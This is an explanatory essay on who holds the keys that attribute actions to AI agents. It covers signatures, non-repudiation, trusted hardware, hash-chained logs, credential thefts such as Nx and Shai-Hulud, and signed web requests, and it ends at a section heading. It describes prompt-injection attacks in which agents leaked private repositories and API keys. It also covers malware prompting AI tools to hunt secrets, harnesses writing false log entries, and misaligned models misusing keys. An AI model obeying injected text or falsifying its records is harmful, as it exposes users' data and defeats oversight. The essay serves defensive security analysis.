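# Who should hold the keys that attribute actions to an AI agent

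## What a signature can and cannot prove about an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can move money, publish code or send a message. The people running the bank, code repository or other company's agent that receives such an action usually want to know whose it was. The standard technical way to show this is a digital signature, a short piece of data, attached to a message, that only someone with a secret key can compute and that anyone can check. Banks, software distributors and email systems used signatures long before there were agents. Security engineers want signatures to provide non-repudiation, meaning that a party cannot credibly deny an act that the evidence ties to it.

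*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) explains in its entry for *non-repudiation service* that such a service gives a third party evidence to weigh after someone denies a communication, but does not prevent the denial. When an AI agent acts, several parties may have something to deny, and the strength of the evidence depends on which of them could have used the key.

### Keys, hashes and signatures

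A signature scheme uses a key pair, two mathematically related values that a program generates together. The private key makes signatures and must stay secret. The public key checks them and can be shared with anyone, because there is no known practical way to derive the private key from it.

Most schemes sign a hash of the message rather than the message itself. A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length (64 characters, in the usual notation, for the common function SHA-256). NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the United States federal standard for signatures, requires a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find an input that matches a given output, or two different inputs with the same output. The hash can therefore stand in for the message. If one digit of an account number in the message changes, the hash changes too.

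To sign a payment order, the sender hashes the order and combines the hash with their private key. The bank hashes the order it receives and checks the result against the signature, using the sender's public key. If someone has altered the amount in transit, the bank's hash won't match the signature and the check fails.

That arithmetic doesn't show who owns the key. Anyone can generate a key pair and announce that it belongs to the President of the United States, to use NIST's own example. So the bank also needs a reason to connect the public key with a person or company. It usually relies on a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an organisation the bank already trusts, that the public key belongs to that owner. The standard defines the owner of a key pair as whoever has authority to use the private key, and the signatory as whoever actually generates a signature with it. A thief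 who signs with a copy of the key is a signatory but not an owner, and the thief's signatures still pass the check.

A valid signature shows that someone able to use the private key signed the message. It does not show why they signed, whether they had read the message, or whether the message is true. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states that a signed log entry records the signer's commitment to the entry's accuracy but does not prove that the logged action happened.

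### Holding the key and meaning the act

NIST's glossary entry for *non-repudiation* collects differing definitions from a dozen or so official documents. One is about linking data to an entity "in possession of the private key". Another is about protection against an individual who falsely denies having performed a particular action. The difference matters when software does the signing. For a person who keeps a key on a card in a wallet and signs one document at a time, the two definitions are nearly equivalent, which is perhaps why the difference caused so little trouble.

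*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how agents get permission to act, distinguishes two kinds of non-repudiation. Key-holder non-repudiation proves that someone able to use a given private key signed a given message, and existing tools do this reliably. Intent non-repudiation would also prove that a person understood and meant the particular act. Nobody knows how to do that for agents, because a person approves a goal, such as "pay this month's invoices", and a model turns it into specific calls through probabilistic reasoning that leaves no cryptographic trace.

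The review argues that more cryptography cannot close this gap and suggests two other ways to close it. One is to bring a person back in for consequential actions. The other is to prove formally that the final action falls within the original instruction, though such a proof is hard to picture for instructions in ordinary language.

Having a person confirm an agent's action proves less than it seems to. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical case in which a firm's agent emails a document to a press address after somebody clicks "confirm" in the chat window. The log shows a click under one employee's account, but it does not show what the employee understood. A properly signed permission naming the recipient and the file would not show that either. Payment systems have the same problem with mandates, which are statements a person signs to limit what an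 agent may do on their behalf. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that a mandate is strong evidence of the facts it contains, but does not show that the signed shopping cart matched what the person had asked for.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for agents, proposes that investigators check which key authorised a transfer, follow the chain of delegation back to a master key, and hold the human behind that key responsible. As a way to allocate losses, this rule is easy to apply, gives key owners a reason to be careful, and doesn't require a court to determine what anyone was thinking. But it decides who pays without establishing who acted, and it is harshest on an owner whose key somebody else used.

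### The parts of an agent, and who can reach the key

The word "agent" covers several parts, often run by different companies. The model weights are the numbers that training produced. The scaffolding is the prompts, tools and code that turn a model into an agent. A runtime launches the agent and carries its requests to the outside world. These programs run on a host, meaning a machine and whoever administers it, though the weights may run on another company's servers. The operator deploys the agent and offers its service, and the user gives it work. A relying party receives the signed request and must decide whether to trust it.

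Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, and the agent pays 8,400 euros into an account that does not belong to the supplier. The bank (the relying party) holds a payment order with a valid signature. The other three parties deny responsibility, and at most one of them is lying, possibly none. The bookkeeper (the user) denies having seen or approved the account number. The company that sells the agent service (the operator) denies sending the order and suspects that someone at the data centre tampered with the machine. The data centre (the host) says it rents out computers and has never touched the key.

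What the bank's signature is worth against each of these denials depends on where the private key was.

| Where the private key sits | Who can obtain a signature from it |
|---|---|
| In the agent's own process (an agent-held key) | The agent, anyone who takes control of the agent, the operator, the host's administrator |
| In the runtime, outside the agent's process (a runtime-held key) | The runtime, whoever can change its code, the host's administrator; the agent can only ask, and the runtime can refuse |
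| In a gateway or proxy that the operator runs | The operator |
| Inside a hardware-protected area of the host | The code loaded there |
| With the service that receives the request | That service, which can confirm what arrived but not who decided to send it |
| On the user's own device | The user, and anyone who gets hold of the device |

Most working systems keep the key under the operator's control. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares projects that issue signed receipts for agents' actions. The executing agent signs in one, the agent platform in another, and a proxy or gateway controlled by the operator in several more. If the operator is under suspicion, all of these receipts are the operator's own account of what happened.

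Moving the private key out of the agent's reach limits how the agent's side can dispute a signature. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents that deal with other companies' agents, a kernel underneath the agent holds the key and signs on request. The agent's side can then no longer say that the model leaked the key. It has to claim that the kernel was compromised, which is a narrower claim that an investigator can look into. A valid signature shows only that the kernel signed the entry, and someone who controls the kernel can have it sign anything. *InterSAGE* therefore goes too far when it concludes that the named agent performed whatever a validly signed entry describes.

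Many organisations also lack complete records of who is responsible for their agents. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. A request from one of the other organisations may carry a valid credential even if it can't be traced to a human sponsor.

### From loaded code to the manufacturer's certificate

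Suppose the data centre wants to prove that its staff could not have signed the 8,400-euro order. It could offer the operator machines with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data even from the machine's administrator. The operator would put the runtime and its key inside. The bank cannot look into the TEE, so it needs a chain of evidence about what is in there, and the chain runs like this:

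1. The operator loads the runtime into the TEE. As it loads, the hardware hashes the code and configuration. This hash is the measurement. A runtime with one altered line would have a different one.
2. The runtime, now inside, generates a fresh key pair. The private key never leaves the TEE. The runtime hands a hash of the public key to the hardware.
3. The hardware writes a short report containing the measurement, the hash of the public key and a random number that the bank has just supplied, which shows that the report is not an old one. It signs the report with its attestation key. The signed report is the attestation.
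4. The bank checks that signature, using a certificate for the attestation key. The certificate leads, possibly through others, to the chip manufacturer's root certificate, which the bank already has.
5. The bank compares the measurement with the hash of a runtime whose source code it, or an auditor it trusts, has read and built.
6. The bank checks the payment order against the public key named in the report.

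If every step succeeds, the bank has good grounds to think that known code, running inside a genuine chip, controls the key that signed the order. The data centre's staff can switch the machine off, but they should not be able to sign with it. The attestation gives the user less protection against the operator, who wrote the code. Code that signs whatever the operator sends it can still pass attestation, so someone has to read the source to check whether it does this.

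The chain also depends on the attestation key. Anyone who extracts this key from a chip can sign reports about code that was never running, and TEE.fail demonstrated such an extraction on fully updated machines.

A measurement describes what the operator loaded, but an agent keeps reading new material after that. *TessPay* (2026), a design for agent payments, runs the agent in a TEE "as a defense against injection attacks" and treats the attestation as proof that the agent stayed inside throughout the payment. But prompt injection works through instructions hidden in material the agent reads, which redirect what it does. These instructions enter as ordinary text through a channel the code is supposed to read, so the measurement is the same whether or not the agent obeyed them.

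### A record that neither agent nor operator can rewrite

A signature covers one message, but disputes are usually about a sequence of actions: what the agent read, what it did next, and whether it did anything else. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) is mainly about scientists who might invent their numbers, but it extends nonrepudiation to agents and gives what is probably the most exact definition available.

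Agent non-repudiation starts with a designation, a rule fixed in advance that picks out the actions that must be accounted for, such as tool calls, file writes or messages. A system provides non-repudiation for that designation if every designated action that took place has an entry in the record, and each entry binds together the acting agent's identity, the inputs and outputs observed at the time, and the action's position in the session. Afterwards no party, including the agent and its operator, can deny or alter any of these without a verifier rejecting the record and identifying the altered entry.

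Keita and Homan get there with a hash chain. An independent server signs an opening entry that fixes the designation, and the hash of that entry is the first link. Each later link is the hash of the new entry joined to the previous link:

link(j) = Hash( entry(j) ‖ link(j−1) )

At the end, the server signs the last link. Suppose the payment is entry 17 of 40. If the operator later edits the account number in that entry, links 17 through 40 all change, and link 40 no longer matches the server's signature. Deleting or moving the entry has the same effect.

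All this would be worthless if the operator could sign a new last link. Keita and Homan address this problem for scientists with a rule they call author-key separation. The author of an experiment must not hold the signing key, since an author who did could produce any attestation. The key belongs with a service that has no stake in the outcome. The rule carries over directly to AI agents, with the agent and its operator in the author's place.

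They also put a bound on false records. Let R be the record of what the observer (the program that watches the session) witnessed, and let R′ be some other record that a cheat presents with a signature σ′. Then

Pr[ Verify(R′, σ′) = 1 and R′ ≠ R ] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

where ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature and ε_hash the chance of finding a hash collision. The reasoning is short. Either R′ has the same hash as R, in which case the cheat can reuse the genuine signature but must have found a collision, or it has a different hash and needs a new signature, which the cheat must have forged. The chance that one or the other happens is at most the sum of the two. Keita and Homan call both terms "practically zero" for the algorithms they use. That is a judgement about known attacks and not a theorem, and NIST warns that the signature algorithms in its standard are not expected to withstand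 a large quantum computer.

The more serious problem is that R represents what the observer witnessed, and the bound does not cover whether that was accurate. The chance that a verifier accepts a record that departs from what really happened is at most ε_sig + ε_hash plus the chance that R was wrong from the start, and no cryptography limits that last term. Keita and Homan acknowledge that an altered operating system or, at a lower level, false firmware can feed the observer false readings, and that their software prevents neither. If someone steals the service's signing key, the bound no longer holds.

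The tool K-Veritas shows how much a signed record depends on the observer that makes it. K-Veritas runs on the machine of the party whose work it records and sends the signing service only a hash of the session. This is good for privacy, but it means the service cannot tell a true session from a false one. Keeping the key elsewhere therefore protects a record from later edits but does little to ensure that the observer recorded the session accurately in the first place.

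In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log kept by a coding agent's harness, their word for the code that calls tools for a model and records what happened. They then made the harness write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. They also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

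Omissions are the harder problem. In a case Zhao constructed, a signed, hash-chained log passes verification and lists three emails, but the firm's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao proves in a simple model that no amount of signing helps here. A suspect who writes the log can produce the same one whether they did only what it lists or also did something forbidden and left it out. Any rule based only on the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases.

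Keita and Homan answer with completeness "by construction", in which a recording hook sits between the agent and its tools, and no designated action can take effect until the hook has recorded it. Telling the agent to keep a log does not count. This works against an agent that cannot get around the hook, but it is weaker against the operator, who installs the hook and could run a second copy of the agent without one.

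A second account kept by someone else does help. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the harness, at the points where it calls the model and acts on its surroundings, and compared it with the harness's own account. On runs for which they had committed to every rule in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarm over 84 clean records. They kept the ledger themselves and had no reason to falsify it, but an operator who writes both accounts could falsify both, so the second would add no protection.

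Figuera therefore proposes that the receiving service sign. The bank in the dispute would issue a receipt for the order it received, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public append-only log. The agent and the operator could not forge such a receipt, even by working together. The scheme needs at least one honest service, and so far, as Figuera concedes, services have no particular reason to take part. In the case of the 8,400 euros, the receipt would establish that the order arrived and what it contained, neither of which is disputed.

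### Why a shared secret convinces only the operator

Some of what systems call signatures are made without a key pair. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine and decides whether an agent's tool calls may proceed. Each message from a user carries a tag computed with HMAC, a method that combines a message with a secret key. The tag covers the user's identity, the session, a hash of the message, a single-use number, and the time. The gateway recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key and checks that the two match. The gateway performed well as access control, stopping every dangerous call that the models attempted in tests with fifteen models and eight attack scenarios.

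Because the gateway holds a copy of the shared secret, its operator can make tags as well as check them. With a key pair, the gateway could check signatures without being able to make them. A judge shown the bookkeeper's tagged message can confirm that the tag fits, but the operator could have written both the message and the tag. The operator can trust the tag because it knows it didn't forge the message, while the judge has only the operator's word for that. Kodathala makes the same point and recommends a private key for each user where evidence has to stand up against the operator.

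The gateway also issues receipts as square barcodes that survive screenshots and compression. All 25 attempts to forge one with a wrong key failed, but in this dispute the party with a motive to forge holds the right key, and the trials did not test that case.

Even with a proper key pair, the tag would cover only the message that the bookkeeper typed, which said to pay the supplier's invoice. The agent supplied the account number later, so the tag would not cover it.

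### Four adversaries

Each party in the dispute could clear itself with a different account of who was at fault. Four of these accounts need separate treatment because a measure that rules out one often does not rule out another.

A hijacked agent is an honest agent under prompt injection. An email in the bookkeeper's inbox might contain text telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks. Surapani and colleagues describe this as borrowed authority, since the attacker starts the action but it runs with the user's permission. The damage depends much more on what the agent was allowed to do than on how clever the text was. The signature is still valid and the measurement is still correct, and Kodathala acknowledges that aiAuthZ's tag does not constrain an injection that runs under the user's own authority. A list of permitted payees can block some of these payments. *APort Vault* (2026)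 tests payment agents against hostile requests, and only 25 of 34,972 trials at one level ended in a payment outside the list. The paper still declines to call the permitted payments innocent, because the list shows where money went, not whether someone had manipulated the model. The best evidence of a hijacking is a record of the agent's inputs, if one was kept, because it will contain the email.

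A misaligned model acts without any such email, because training has given it goals that its user and operator do not share. It can use an agent-held key freely, and it can ask a runtime to sign something that looks routine. A complete and truthful record would show ordinary inputs followed by a wrong account number, just as it would after an honest mistake. Non-repudiation can attribute the act to the agent, but it cannot distinguish malice from error. A runtime that refuses to sign for unknown accounts would at least have stopped the payment.

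A dishonest host or operator controls the machine, so it can read an agent-held key, run an altered copy of the agent, drop log entries, or sign an order itself and blame the model. Figuera designs for such an adversary, which controls both the agent and the operator's infrastructure. Host and operator still need separate treatment when they are separate companies. A TEE is supposed to protect the operator's code from the host, but it protects the user from the operator only to the extent that somebody has checked the code.

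An outside key thief has only a copy of the key and controls none of the machinery. Thieves stole such credentials from machines that run coding agents in both 2025 and 2026. The thief's order to the bank is indistinguishable from a genuine one, so the owner needs other evidence. A log that an independent service keeps can help, because a stolen signing key does not let the thief add an entry to it. An order with no matching entry supports the claim of theft, but it equally supports the claim that the operator bypassed its own log. Figuera would use the public log's clock, not the time written in the receipt, to judge whether a signature came before or after a key's cancellation, because a thief can write any date into a receipt. The owner's signatures and the thief's still look alike for the days between the theft and its discovery.

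## Thefts of credentials that coding agents could read, 2025 and 2026

A coding agent usually works with whatever credentials its developer has left on the machine, as Ganesan observes in *Agent Authenticator* (2026). This is the simplest way to give an agent access. The credentials might include a login for a cloud service, a token for a code-hosting site or a private key. The agent, every program it starts and any malware running under the same account can read them. Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 show that once someone else controls the credentials or the agent, a service can determine little about who acted.

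### Bearer tokens and signing keys

Most of these credentials are bearer tokens, strings of characters that a program sends with its request. The service grants the request to whoever sends the right string. API keys work this way, as do the personal access tokens that developers create on the code-hosting site GitHub to let a program into their account. A thief can use a copied token from any machine, for anything the token permits.

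A program with a signing key sends a signature that is valid for only one message, and never sends the key itself. Someone who intercepts a signed request can at most resend it, whereas someone who intercepts a token can write new requests. A signing key also avoids the weakness of aiAuthZ's shared secret. With a bearer token, the service can show a third party only its own log entry recording that the token arrived.

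But all of this depends on the private key staying secret, and a key in a file that the agent can open is as easy to copy as a token. The malware in two of the thefts below also took SSH keys, which are private keys that developers use to log in to servers. With a technique called DPoP, the service ties a token to a key pair and accepts the token only from a program that can also sign with the private key. A stolen token is then useless by itself, but a thief who can read the token's folder can probably read the key's folder too.

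### Agents turned against their own users

An attacker can misuse an agent's access without stealing the credential. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration, on repositories set up for the purpose, in which a user had connected Anthropic's Claude to their GitHub account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside tools. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues, or bug reports, in a public repository. Anyone can file an issue there, and one of them contained a prompt injection. The agent then read the user's private repositories and put what it found in a public pull request, a proposed change to the code. The material included the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

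The attacker never had the user's token. The agent could reach the private data because the MCP server works on the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. GitHub's log would therefore show the user reading their own repositories and opening a pull request, as if they had done it on purpose. Ganesan calls this failure missing attribution, meaning that the service can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, and nothing ties an action to the person who authorised it.

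The user's denial ("my agent did that, and I never asked it to") is true, but GitHub has no good way to check it. The malicious issue supports the denial because it was filed under another account's name, but a user who wanted to leak something and blame the agent could have filed it from a second account. Claude's desktop program asks users by default to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow", in which case there are no individual confirmations to use as evidence.

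In 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University got three agents, made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub, to reveal credentials. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports on the attack, which Guan named "Comment and Control". All three agents ran on GitHub's build servers, where they read text that outsiders can post. Anthropic's agent, which reviewed code for security problems, revealed credentials as one of its findings or in the job's log. Google's agent revealed a complete API key.

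Anyone who copied such a key could act as the project that owned it. The API provider would record the thief's requests under the project's key and presumably bill the project for them. The leak would look like ordinary output from the project's agent. An investigator who found that output would at least learn when the key leaked, which most victims of key theft don't know.

All three companies confirmed the problem and paid Guan a bounty. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of them published an advisory. The lack of advisories affects evidence as well as security, because a project that doesn't know its key may have leaked has no reason to cancel it.

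### The Nx theft

In the next, much larger theft, criminals published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on 26 August 2025. The malware searched for GitHub tokens, SSH keys, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and tokens for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025), by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counts 2,349 distinct stolen credentials. About half still worked when GitGuardian checked them.

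The body of GitGuardian's analysis reports at least one of these stolen secrets in each of 1,079 GitHub repositories. Its summary, and Ganesan after it, give 1,079 as the number of developer machines the secrets came from. The number of machines may be close to that, but not all of them were developers' machines. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) found that the malware had also run in automated build pipelines.

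The malware posted what it stole in new public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts, so the account names made it look as if hundreds of developers had published their own passwords. Anyone could download the repositories until GitHub disabled them about eight hours later.

Two days after the first theft, someone used the stolen GitHub tokens to make the victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 5,500 repositories belonging to over 400 users and organisations. GitGuardian counted 10,767, which contained another 82,901 secrets. The change would appear in each victim's log as the victim's own act and would look the same as a mistake or a deliberate leak.

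A comparison across accounts cleared the victims. Wiz saw that the changes all fell within roughly ten hours and seemed to come from a single automated process, and that the repositories' new names all followed the same pattern. Each victim's denial was believable because hundreds of other people had the same story. A thief who robs one developer and does only what that developer might plausibly do leaves no such pattern.

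This theft also involved AI agents. A third of the infected systems had at least one AI command-line tool installed, and the malware prompted these tools to search for secrets. GitGuardian found that on 366 systems where this happened, only 95 of the tools produced the requested file, and some refused outright. The refusals wouldn't have protected the credentials, because the rest of the malware could search the same files without an agent.

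### The Shai-Hulud worm

While the Nx thieves mostly exposed what belonged to their victims, Shai-Hulud, a worm that first appeared in September 2025, used its victims' identities to attack other people. When it found an npm token, it logged in to the registry "as the compromised developer", according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the United States cybersecurity agency. It then added itself to other packages and published them, and anyone who installed one could become the next victim. It got into more than 500 packages, including some from the security company CrowdStrike, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). On npm, each release looked like a maintainer's routine update to their own package.

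A second wave of the worm came in November. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyses what it collected from 6,943 machines, 59% of them build servers. The machines held 33,185 distinct secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked at the time of the analysis. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would have done little to protect it.

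The wave of May 2026 casts more doubt on signatures as a fix. It hit TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries whose releases did not depend on a long-lived token. Instead, GitHub issued an identity token for each release run. TanStack's build server used this token to publish the package and to get a provenance statement signed, which records the repository, release process and build service that produced the package. The attackers got their own code into a release run, took the identity token during the run, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

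The signatures on all 84 were valid. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the project that maintains the standard for such statements, adds that the statements were accurate. They gave the correct repository, release process and build service, so a relying party that checked all three would have accepted the malware. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) notes that the attackers had not modified the release process itself. The one anomaly was that both runs had produced packages despite ending in failure, which the usual tools for checking provenance don't check.

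SLSA argues that its stricter level, which keeps the signing identity out of reach of the code being built, would have prevented this attack. It has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound because the attackers relied on reaching that identity from the build. SLSA also concedes that no level of its standard shows whether the code that ran was the code the developer intended.

In August 2026 a variant called CHAINDROP spread from the account of the maintainer of keyv, a widely used storage library. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) counted over 400 infected packages, and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* later reported at least 868. The project's own release pipeline built and published the first infected versions, according to Zscaler's *Tracking Shai-Hulud* (2026).

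The CHAINDROP worm changed code under the author name "claude". Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, lets whoever submits a change enter any author name. A developer reading the history could easily conclude that an AI agent had made the worm's changes. A developer whose agent had inserted something harmful could also now blame the worm.

### How common readable credentials are

Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, tried to measure how MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside services, get their credentials. He collected 5,205 repositories from GitHub, favouring popular ones, and had a language model read each one's README file, the page that explains how to install and use the software. He reported that 88% of servers need credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that lets a service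 issue tokens that expire and permit only certain actions.

These figures are rough. About 30% of the repositories turned out not to contain real servers, so the sample is smaller than 5,205. Skverer doubts that the model judged the 88% correctly. For a further 26.4% of servers, the model found a mention of credentials but could not tell what kind. The three shares add up to 88%, and static credentials account for roughly six in seven of the servers whose type the model could identify. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells credential management, but static keys are so much more common that a fair amount of error wouldn't change the conclusion. One reason, as Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out, is that many of the services people want to connect don't support OAuth.

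GitGuardian made a narrower and more reliable count, of secrets that people had published by mistake. Its scan of public GitHub found 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked when it found them. The second number is a minimum, since GitGuardian can test a secret only if it has built a check for that service. Several official setup guides contribute to these leaks by instructing users to put the key directly in the configuration file.

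### What a leak does to signatures made before and after it

Suppose the bookkeeper's company in the earlier example had signed its payment orders with a key that its agent could read. Malware copies the key on 3 March. The company notices on 20 March and revokes the key the same day by telling the certificate's issuer to declare the certificate invalid. The bank holds a signed order for 8,400 euros, and the company denies sending it.

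The answer depends on when somebody signed the order. The date written in the order can't prove that, so the bank needs a trusted timestamp. It sends a hash of the signed order to an independent service, which adds the current time and signs the hash and the time together. The timestamp proves that the signature existed by that time, but not how long before then it was made.

| Evidence of when the signature existed | What the signature proves about the order |
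|---|---|
| Timestamp before 3 March | It came from the company's side, unless an earlier leak went unnoticed |
| Timestamp between 3 and 20 March | It came from the company or the thief |
| Timestamp after 20 March only | Very little, and the bank should have refused an order that first arrived then |
| No timestamp | It came from the company or the thief, whatever date it carries |

The last row is the worst for honest businesses because a single leak casts doubt on every order a company has signed with that key, including orders from years before the theft, unless they were timestamped when they were signed.

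It also lets the company disown orders that it did send. Cryptographers saw this problem soon after the invention of digital signatures in the 1970s. A signer who regrets a contract can leak their own private key anonymously, claim that someone stole it, and disown the contract. Nobody can tell from the signature whether the theft was real. Readable credentials on agents' machines make the excuse much more believable, because such thefts are now common and well documented, and a company that wants to disown a payment can blame a real attack such as Shai-Hulud.

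The usual responses to credential theft are revocation, timestamping, and a rule that the owner is liable until they report the loss. All three help, but they work less well for agents.

Revocation stops relying parties from accepting new signatures, but only if the owner notices the theft and acts, which often doesn't happen. GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that still worked in 2022 and found that over 64% of them still worked in January 2026. In a joint study with Google, it matched 4.5% of a million leaked private keys to trusted website certificates, then sent more than 4,000 warnings to 600 organisations. Fewer than one in ten responded. The certificates were finally revoked when the researchers contacted the authorities that had issued them, which suggests that revocation works better when it doesn't depend on the victim. CHAINDROP's makers tried to discourage revocation by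 putting a warning next to each stolen GitHub token that blocking it would crash customers' live servers. In the TanStack case, revocation could achieve little because the identity token lasted for only one run and the malicious packages had already been released.

Timestamps protect older signatures only if somebody knows when the key leaked. In the Nx theft, the malicious versions appeared on 26 August 2025, so that theft can't explain a signature timestamped the week before. Nobody can give such a date for a key that has been readable on a laptop for two years. As a partial remedy, Ganesan proposes signing the records of an agent's actions with a forward-secure key. The software replaces this key at intervals and destroys the old one, so a thief who takes today's key can't sign records for last month. This works against an outsider, but an owner who controls the software could keep the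 old keys, which is one reason to hold the keys in hardware.

The liability rule deals most directly with false claims of theft. It makes owners responsible for everything signed with their key before they report its loss, so a company can't escape an order it regrets by later claiming that the key was stolen. The rule also gives owners a reason to report losses quickly. But it is harsh on people who don't know they need to report anything, as GitGuardian thought was true of many Nx victims. Like the master-key proposal, it also doesn't establish who signed.

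None of the three replies would have helped the user in the GitHub MCP demonstration. The user had not lost a key, so they had nothing to revoke or report, and a timestamp would only have confirmed when their agent opened the pull request. Moving the key out of the agent's reach would prevent copying, but a hijacked agent could still request a signature.

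## Signed web requests and payment mandates: the operator's key and the user's key

Agents in commercial use already send signed messages in two main ways. An operator can sign the web requests that its agents make, so that websites recognise them. A user can sign a payment mandate that shows a shop what the agent may buy. Both methods improve on a token stored in a developer's folder. The signed request identifies the operator and the mandate identifies the user, although in some versions of the mandate the operator produces the "user's" signature.

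### How a website checks a signed request

Websites have long sorted automated visitors by the name a program gives itself or by its internet address. Any program can give a false name, and many companies rent addresses from the same cloud provider. HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) is a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. It lets a program sign chosen parts of a web request, but leaves open which parts to sign and where to find the public key. An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth is settling both questions for bots and agents. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, give the group's current draft, which works as follows:

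1. The operator publishes its public keys in a directory at an address it controls, usually a fixed location on its own website.
2. When the agent makes a request, the operator's software writes out the parts to be signed, adds a creation time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key, and signs the resulting text.
3. The request carries three extra lines, which hold the signature, a list of what it covers and the address of the directory.
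4. The website fetches the directory, or uses a stored copy, and finds the key. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature.

The rebuilt text has to match the signed text exactly. Engineers at the ticket seller SeatGeek listed the errors that can make a genuine signature fail verification, such as assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order.

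The draft only requires a signature to cover the directory's address and either the website's name or the page's full address. If the signature covers only the website's name, anyone who observes the request can reuse it for any page, action or content on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. The signature doesn't cover the body of the request, which would normally contain the contents of an order form, unless the operator adds a hash of the body. Meunier and Major left the hash optional because most automated requests only fetch pages.

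This is enough to let a known visitor in, but it is poor evidence of what the visitor ordered. Suppose an agent orders two concert tickets and the site's records show twenty. If the signature covered only the site's name, it would be valid for either order. The operator can argue that the site, or someone who saw the request, attached the signature to a different order, and a judge could not tell from the signature whether that was true.

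### From a web address to a company

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, OpenAI signs requests from the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work and publishes the public keys in a directory at chatgpt.com. Cloudflare, Akamai, HUMAN and Vercel, which filter or deliver traffic for other companies' websites, check these signatures automatically. OpenAI encourages sites that use HUMAN to let the verified traffic through to their sign-in and checkout pages. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* says that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore also signs requests by default, but that signing is still niche on the open web.

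The companies went ahead before the standard was finished. The working group adopted its first draft only in September 2026, replacing a proposal that Meunier and Major had submitted as individuals. The draft expires in March 2027 unless it is updated, and its details may change.

The signature identifies a web address, not a company. Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent" or whether anyone authorised the request. A website's owner connects chatgpt.com with OpenAI because they already know who controls that domain. If the domain is unfamiliar, the owner can tell only that the same party has come back, and that party can abandon the address and set up another at any time.

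The website can also attribute a request to the wrong company if it looks up keys by their identifier alone, so it has to record which directory each key came from. The wrongly credited company will not notice, because the site never consults that company's directory.

If the domain is well known and the website is careful, OpenAI could not credibly deny that its key had signed a request to that website in the stated period, unless it claimed that someone had stolen the key. It could still say that it doesn't know, or won't reveal, which user was responsible. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* reproduces OpenAI's directory as it stood in 2025, with a single key in it, and SeatGeek's engineers worked with the same key. When all of an operator's customers share one key, the signature doesn't identify which customer a request was made for. It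 also doesn't identify the model or the particular running copy.

Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator and marks the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control the agent. A website's owner can therefore tell that someone outside OpenAI may have been behind a request, but has to ask OpenAI who it was, and OpenAI would answer from its own logs.

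The signature also does not show that an AI agent was involved. The operator can use the same key to sign requests from an engineer's test script or from a model. In the Web Bot Auth draft, "agent" means a web client such as a browser, whatever is directing it. An operator that wanted to blame its model for a request could sign one that the model never made. The draft allows a second party to add its own signature to a request, but Meunier and Major warn that this signature does not express authorisation, delegation or consent.

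Many agents don't sign anything. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, explains that some agents work inside the user's own browser or phone, so the website may receive the same cookies, account name and device information it would get from the person. GitHub had this problem in the Invariant Labs demonstration. A missing signature doesn't show that a human was at the keyboard. Loosemore advises organisations to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, and to ask the person again before any consequential action. Payment mandates are a way to keep proof of the person's answer.

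### Who signs what in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

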